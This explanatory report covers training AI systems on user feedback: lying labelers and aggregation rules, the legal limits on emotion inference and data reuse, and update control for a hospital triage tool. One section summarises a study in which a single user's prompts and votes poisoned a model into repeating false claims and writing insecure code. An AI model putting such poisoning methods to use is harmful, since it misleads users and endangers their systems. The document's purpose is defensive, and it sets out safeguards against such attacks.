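One user who exaggerates a preference can greatly reduce the total value to all users. Suppose ten nurses each value explanation A at 1 and explanation B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also uses a lot of bold type, which none of them cares about. If the eleventh nurse pretends to like bold type enough to value B at 11, a method that adds up the reported values picks B, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01. This only works if the method lets one person claim a preference stronger than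 those of the other ten combined.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one lying labeler can do nearly unlimited damage of this sort to Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method that maximises a cautious estimate of total value. Their proof uses constructed worst cases, so it doesn't show how often real labelers could find such a lie.

### Why a strategyproof method can perform badly

A strategyproof method removes the incentive to lie but has its own worst case. The proof treats an election as a training problem in which each candidate is an output and each voter is a labeler who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory shows that any such rule either always elects one particular voter's favourite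 (a dictatorship) or only ever chooses between the same two candidates.

Suppose a method always follows the first of ten labelers, who likes X best and Y second, while the other nine like Y best and X least. The method picks X, which has a total value of about 1, over Y, which has a total value of almost 10. A method that only ever chooses between two outputs may miss a third that everyone prefers. Choosing randomly among such methods doesn't avoid the problem.

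In the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* labelers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best attainable welfare, which is 10% with ten labelers and 1% with a hundred. When labelers largely agree, however, even following one of them works well.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines which strategyproof rules could still be useful. One is random dictatorship, which follows a participant chosen at random. Another is voting by issues, which settles each issue separately.

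### Taking a median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that also treats each feature separately:

1. From each labeler's comparisons, estimate their weights and a range of other plausible weights.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
3. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable medians in the set.
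4. Choose the policy with the best score.

The method assumes that developers can adjust every feature independently. Each feature then works like the nurses' vote on the number of reasons, and overstating a weight doesn't help. In practice, features are often linked. For example, a more detailed explanation is usually longer. The method also assumes that developers know the relevant features and that values are simple weighted sums of them.

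The protection is only approximate, because errors in the estimated weights can change which way a median points and so give someone a reason to lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that a labeler can gain by lying is

κ√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features and κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The loss of welfare, compared with the best policy, is at most about

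√(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*),

where κ\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as more labelers take part, but the second grows. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. This suits a small panel of annotators better than a chatbot with millions of users who each react a few times.

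The first term also relies on the median being close to the average, which it isn't when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 nurses slightly like abbreviations (a weight of 0.1) and 40 find them unreadable (−1). The median is 0.1, so the tool uses abbreviations even though the average is −0.34. Adding more nurses in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

### Votes that plant false claims

An attacker doesn't need access to the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could plant content in a model trained on user feedback, using only prompts and votes.

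The experiments tested three kinds of content on a small open model, usually with 10% of the training examples malicious. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose false claims about an invented animal as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%, and false financial news about 81% of the time, up from 34%. It also wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

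The false claims were much less successful outside multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers, the model usually went back to what it had learned earlier. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the planted content. Steering a model towards insecure code it could already write seems easier than teaching it a new falsehood.

The researchers simulated the feedback and used models with about 7 billion parameters. Most of the results come from a training method that uses single likes and dislikes. With direct preference optimisation, the reported rates were only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that the study couldn't test. The study shows that votes can change more than style, but it doesn't establish that one person could change a current commercial chatbot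 in this way.

### Defences and the people they might silence

#### Limits on each user's influence

A developer can cap how many of one user's votes enter training, and the cap should be a fixed number rather than a share of the data. Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, and that 100 of them still had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones. If each account can contribute five votes on a topic, someone who needs 100 has to control 20 accounts.

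The cap also restricts honest specialists. If one nurse sees most of a hospital's young patients, that nurse may supply nearly all the corrections about children. Sending votes above the cap to an expert, instead of discarding them, would keep that nurse's knowledge.

#### Robust aggregation

Medians and similar methods limit the effect of extreme reports, so they are useful for matters of taste, such as the length of an explanation. But they can override a large minority that has a good reason, such as 40 nurses who can't read the abbreviations. A developer should check whether a sizeable group is at one extreme before treating those reports as noise.

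Medians offer little protection on rare topics. If only three accounts have commented on an unusual drug and two are fake, the fake accounts are the majority. Factual questions also shouldn't be decided by vote, because the one nurse who has noticed a fault may be right.

#### Identity and anomaly checks

Caps and medians both fail if an attacker can open accounts freely. A hospital can require staff logins, but a public service has to rely on weaker checks. Users' own descriptions of their expertise are poor proof of it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites research in which many crowdworkers gave false answers to screening questions, for example about their experience, to get better-paid tasks.

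Identity checks can discourage people from giving feedback if they fear being judged, as Almog's workers did. A hospital could replace names with codes, so that software can count each person's votes without showing managers who cast them. People with rare jobs might still be recognisable, and some may stay silent.

Anomaly checks look for unusual patterns, such as many accounts making the same claim within an hour. Honest users can produce the same pattern. The complaints about the test alert that a hospital released by mistake came in such a burst, and a filter that deleted bursts would have hidden the fault. Holding unusual feedback for review is better than deleting it.

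A developer can also estimate the quality of each user's judgments. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses differences in performance between models to filter and weight preferences from unvetted users. This could underweight users who have good reasons to prefer the supposedly weaker model's answers, such as readers who need plainer language.

#### Human review of factual changes

Before training, experts can check feedback that would teach a model a new fact or change an old one. After training, developers can compare the old and new models' answers to questions about the topics in the feedback, and scan generated code for security flaws. These checks are the most direct defence against planted falsehoods, but they are slow, and reviewers can miss a plausible false claim in an obscure field.

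Reviewers may also reject true claims that their reference works don't yet contain. Those most affected would include patients with rare diseases and nurses who are the first to notice a side effect. Reviewers need an "unresolved" category, so that these reports lead to an investigation without entering the training data.

#### Keeping personal updates separate

Storing a preference as a personal instruction removes the reason to exaggerate it. A nurse who wants four reasons can ask for four and get them, without changing what colleagues see. An attacker who plants a false claim this way affects only their own account. Personal instructions can't help with triage ratings, which shouldn't depend on the user.

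Keeping each user's instructions separate can hide a need that many people share. If every colour-blind nurse changes the tool's red and green labels only for their own use, the default stays unreadable for the next one. Developers should therefore look for instructions that several users have given, even if those users are a small part of the staff.

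## Consent, legal limits and control of updates

A hospital may have no right to train on the feedback it collects, even if that feedback is honest and accurate. In the European Union, for example, the AI Act allows software to infer annoyance from what a nurse types, but generally not from the nurse's voice or face.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it took effect on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this ban unchanged.

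The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The table applies the Commission's interpretation to the triage nurse.

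| Signal | Banned at work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The typed words "not again" | No | The content of a text isn't biometric data |
| An annoyed tone of voice | Yes | Voice is biometric |
| The rhythm of the nurse's typing | Yes, if software infers emotion from it | The Commission counts keystrokes as biometric |
| A frown that software only detects | No | Detecting an expression isn't inferring an emotion |
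| A frown that software interprets as annoyance | Yes | The software infers an emotion from a face |
| A brain response to an unexpected rating | Probably | Brain recordings are biometric, and the Act lists surprise as an emotion |
| Signs of fatigue | No | Fatigue is a physical state |

Avoiding the word "emotion" is unlikely to exempt a system from the ban. EMPATHIC, for example, does not label feelings, but the Commission interprets "emotions" broadly and warns against evading the ban by calling anger an "attitude". A score for displeasure based on a nurse's face would probably fall under the ban too.

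Dictation is a harder case because software must process the speaker's voice to turn a remark like "Not again" into text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool. A hospital can avoid both questions by training only on what nurses type.

#### Who the ban protects, and the exceptions

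The Commission's definition of a workplace covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre can't use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but this ban doesn't cover its customers. A doctor may use emotion recognition while examining a patient, but if the system also picks up staff, the hospital has to take precautions against screening them. Face-reading AI tutors like those described earlier are banned if a school requires students to use them, but not if someone uses one privately to learn a language.

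The exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and "safety" means protecting life and health. General monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. An employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. A hospital probably couldn't justify detecting nurses' annoyance as a way to make triage safer, because it could ask the nurses instead. Data collected under an exception, such as stress readings from someone handling dangerous chemicals, can't be used for any other purpose, including training a triage tool.

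The Act's reasons for the ban are the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Both also apply to text, in which outsiders often misread the writer's emotions, so an employer's analysis of text may be legal but still unreliable or unfair. A separate EU directive on platform work goes further for people who work through apps, such as couriers. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state, whether or not the data is biometric. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

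Some organisations want a wider ban that would cover, for example, emotion recognition in migration. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found no immediate need for one, citing a lack of evidence that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would be insufficient. Those rules had not yet taken effect, so there had been little opportunity to gather such evidence.

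### Notice and continued learning

Organisations that use emotion recognition where it is allowed must inform the people exposed to it, a duty that the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendments gave some companies until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content but didn't delay this duty. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *EU AI Act update*, points out that an organisation can often combine this notice with its data-protection notices, and that giving notice doesn't make a banned use lawful. The duty doesn't cover emotions inferred from text, but data-protection law requires the hospital to tell nurses what it does with their comments.

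The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and permitted emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool could fall into both groups, so its developer should plan for the earlier date.

One of the postponed rules, Article 15(4), covers systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this feedback loop as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use comes to differ from its training data. The triage tool could pass on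 its own bias against one ethnic group if its developer trained it on final decisions in which nurses had mostly left its outputs unchanged.

Article 15(4) sets no numerical limit. The remedies described earlier, such as recording some nurses' judgements before they see the rating and having experts review a random sample, would be good ways to comply. To find the bias, the hospital may need data on ethnicity, which data-protection law treats as sensitive. A new Article 4a allows its use in exceptional cases, if other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) wouldn't work. The hospital can't pass the sensitive data to others, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

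A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. An update could therefore bring an old triage tool under the rules, so the developer should record how much each update changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Reusing a reaction for another purpose

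Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that even for a simple prediction, "how you use that information is a separate governance question". Bogen was discussing Claude Code's search for swear words, which Anthropic uses to monitor the product. A signal collected for one purpose can be used in other parts of a product without users expecting or agreeing to it. For example, a company could use a count of annoyed messages as a training reward, and later to judge which employees are difficult, without collecting any new data.

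Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must specify why it is collecting personal data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If a hospital records clinicians' reasons for overriding the system to document patients' care, it needs to assess separately whether it may also use them for training. It should settle this before it collects them.

Consent is usually a weak legal basis between an employer and an employee. The GDPR requires it to be freely given, but a nurse may fear the consequences of refusing. The hospital will generally need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the nurse. In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority said the bank had to weigh employees' interests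 separately because of their subordinate position.

Corrections can also contain patients' data. A note such as "Ran from the car park, pulse normal after ten minutes' rest" is health information, which needs additional legal justification, and the patient may still be identifiable after their name is removed. For training, the developer could reduce the note to "exertion before arrival, fast first pulse, normal second pulse", which keeps the medical lesson but omits the location.

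Deleting the note is harder after training because removing it from the database doesn't remove its effect on the model's weights. The developer can leave the note out of future training or retrain from an earlier version, which may be expensive. European data-protection authorities decide case by case whether a trained model contains personal data, so developers should keep a list of the examples used for each version. The rules may also change. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

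### What AI providers do with conversations and ratings

A hospital that builds its tool on another company's model also has to check that company's terms. The table compares the terms of three large providers as of the end of 2025.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumers' chats | On unless the user opts out | The user chooses, but the switch was preset to "on" when Anthropic introduced it | On by default for adults |
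| How long the provider keeps consumers' chats | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |
| Ratings from consumers who opted out | May allow training on the whole conversation | May allow training on the rated conversation | May allow use of the related chat |
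| Training on business customers' data | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default for Workspace customers |

Clicking a rating button can let a provider train on data that an opt-out would otherwise exclude. Anthropic's business terms allowed it to train on material that users submitted as feedback, even though it didn't train on business customers' other data by default. A nurse who clicked thumbs-down to report a wrong answer could have sent a patient's details to the provider for training.

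Providers change their terms, so a hospital should check its contract before using a tool and again after each change. It should also disable the provider's rating buttons or send the ratings to its own database. A consumer account is unsuitable for patient data even with training switched off, because the provider still stores the conversation for a time.

### Predetermined change control plans

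In the United States, the maker of a medical device often needs a new authorisation from the FDA before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain future changes authorised in advance. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The device must keep its intended use.
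- A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the performance that the new version must reach.
- An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and how the maker will control the risks.

The maker can release a change without a new submission only if the change follows the plan and the new version passes every test in the protocol.

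This can work for corrections if the maker knows in advance what it wants to learn from them. For example, a plan could allow retraining on expert-reviewed cases in which nurses took a second pulse reading. It couldn't allow the tool to learn whatever nurses teach it, because the maker couldn't describe or test those changes beforehand. Extending an adult triage tool to children would normally need a new submission, even if many nurses requested it.

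Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of an authorised device whose maker had a plan for future modifications. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later drew attention to the plan. This shows that the FDA accepts planned changes to AI, but not that it has accepted training on users' corrections.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. If the developer defined and documented a change at the first assessment, it doesn't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Developers will also have to monitor their systems after release. *Recital 155* gives the risks of continued learning as one reason for this.

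These plans suit slow, specific updates better than Cursor's five-hour cycle. They don't rule out a fast cycle, but each version would have to pass every test in the protocol, and some outcomes take weeks to appear.

### One update of the triage tool

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses version 12 of the triage tool. The developer's documented plan allows retraining to improve how the tool handles repeated pulse readings, but it doesn't allow changes to the five triage levels or to which patients the tool covers. All the figures below are invented.

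1. Notice. Before using the tool, nurses read that it stores their overrides and typed reasons, that experts may use these for training, and that managers can't see individual records. The hospital has consulted staff representatives. The notice also explains how to object, and that the microphone is only for dictation.
2. Collection. The nurse changes "urgent" to "routine" and types the reason. The software stores both with the tool's version, the information on the screen and a code in place of the nurse's name. It doesn't analyse the muttered "not again" or keep the recording.
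3. Review. An expert finds the second, normal pulse reading in the patient's file and confirms that the patient was well the next day. The developer removes identifying details and adds the second reading to the input. The case then joins 400 others that experts have reviewed, including seriously ill patients whose pulse stayed fast.
4. Limits. Before training, the hospital and the developer agree that the new version must give fewer false "urgent" ratings than version 12 and miss no more urgent patients. They also set limits for each age and ethnic group. Nurses' approval can't override any of these limits, as users' approval did when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update.
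5. Training and first test. The developer trains a candidate and tests it on 2,000 past patients, of whom 200 needed urgent care. False "urgent" ratings fall from 180 to 150, but missed urgent patients rise from 10 to 13. The difference of three could be due to chance, but the candidate still fails.
6. Second test. Experts find that the candidate now gives too little weight to a fast pulse even when there is no second reading. The developer adds examples of seriously ill patients with only one reading and trains again. The second candidate needs 2,000 new test cases, because the developer has already used the results from the first set to improve it. On these, version 12 misses 11 urgent patients and gives 178 false "urgent" ratings, while the candidate misses 9 and gives 155. It also stays within the limits for each group.
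7. Approval. A named person at the hospital checks that the change fits the plan and signs the release. The log records the training examples, the settings, both sets of test results and the reason for rejecting the first candidate.
8. Limited release. For two weeks, the candidate rates patients in the background without showing nurses its ratings. It then becomes version 13 in one department. Staff monitor missed urgent patients, overrides and differences between groups, because 200 urgent test cases are too few to reveal a rare failure.
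9. Reversal. The hospital keeps version 12 ready, including its weights, instructions, thresholds and databases, since restoring the weights alone might not restore its behaviour. If version 13 crosses a safety limit, staff switch back and recheck every waiting patient whom it rated.
10. Later requests. If the patient who ran from the car park asks for their data to be deleted, the log links the original note to version 13. The hospital assesses the request, and if it has to delete the data, the developer removes the example before training version 14. They also assess whether version 13 can stay in use or needs retraining without it.
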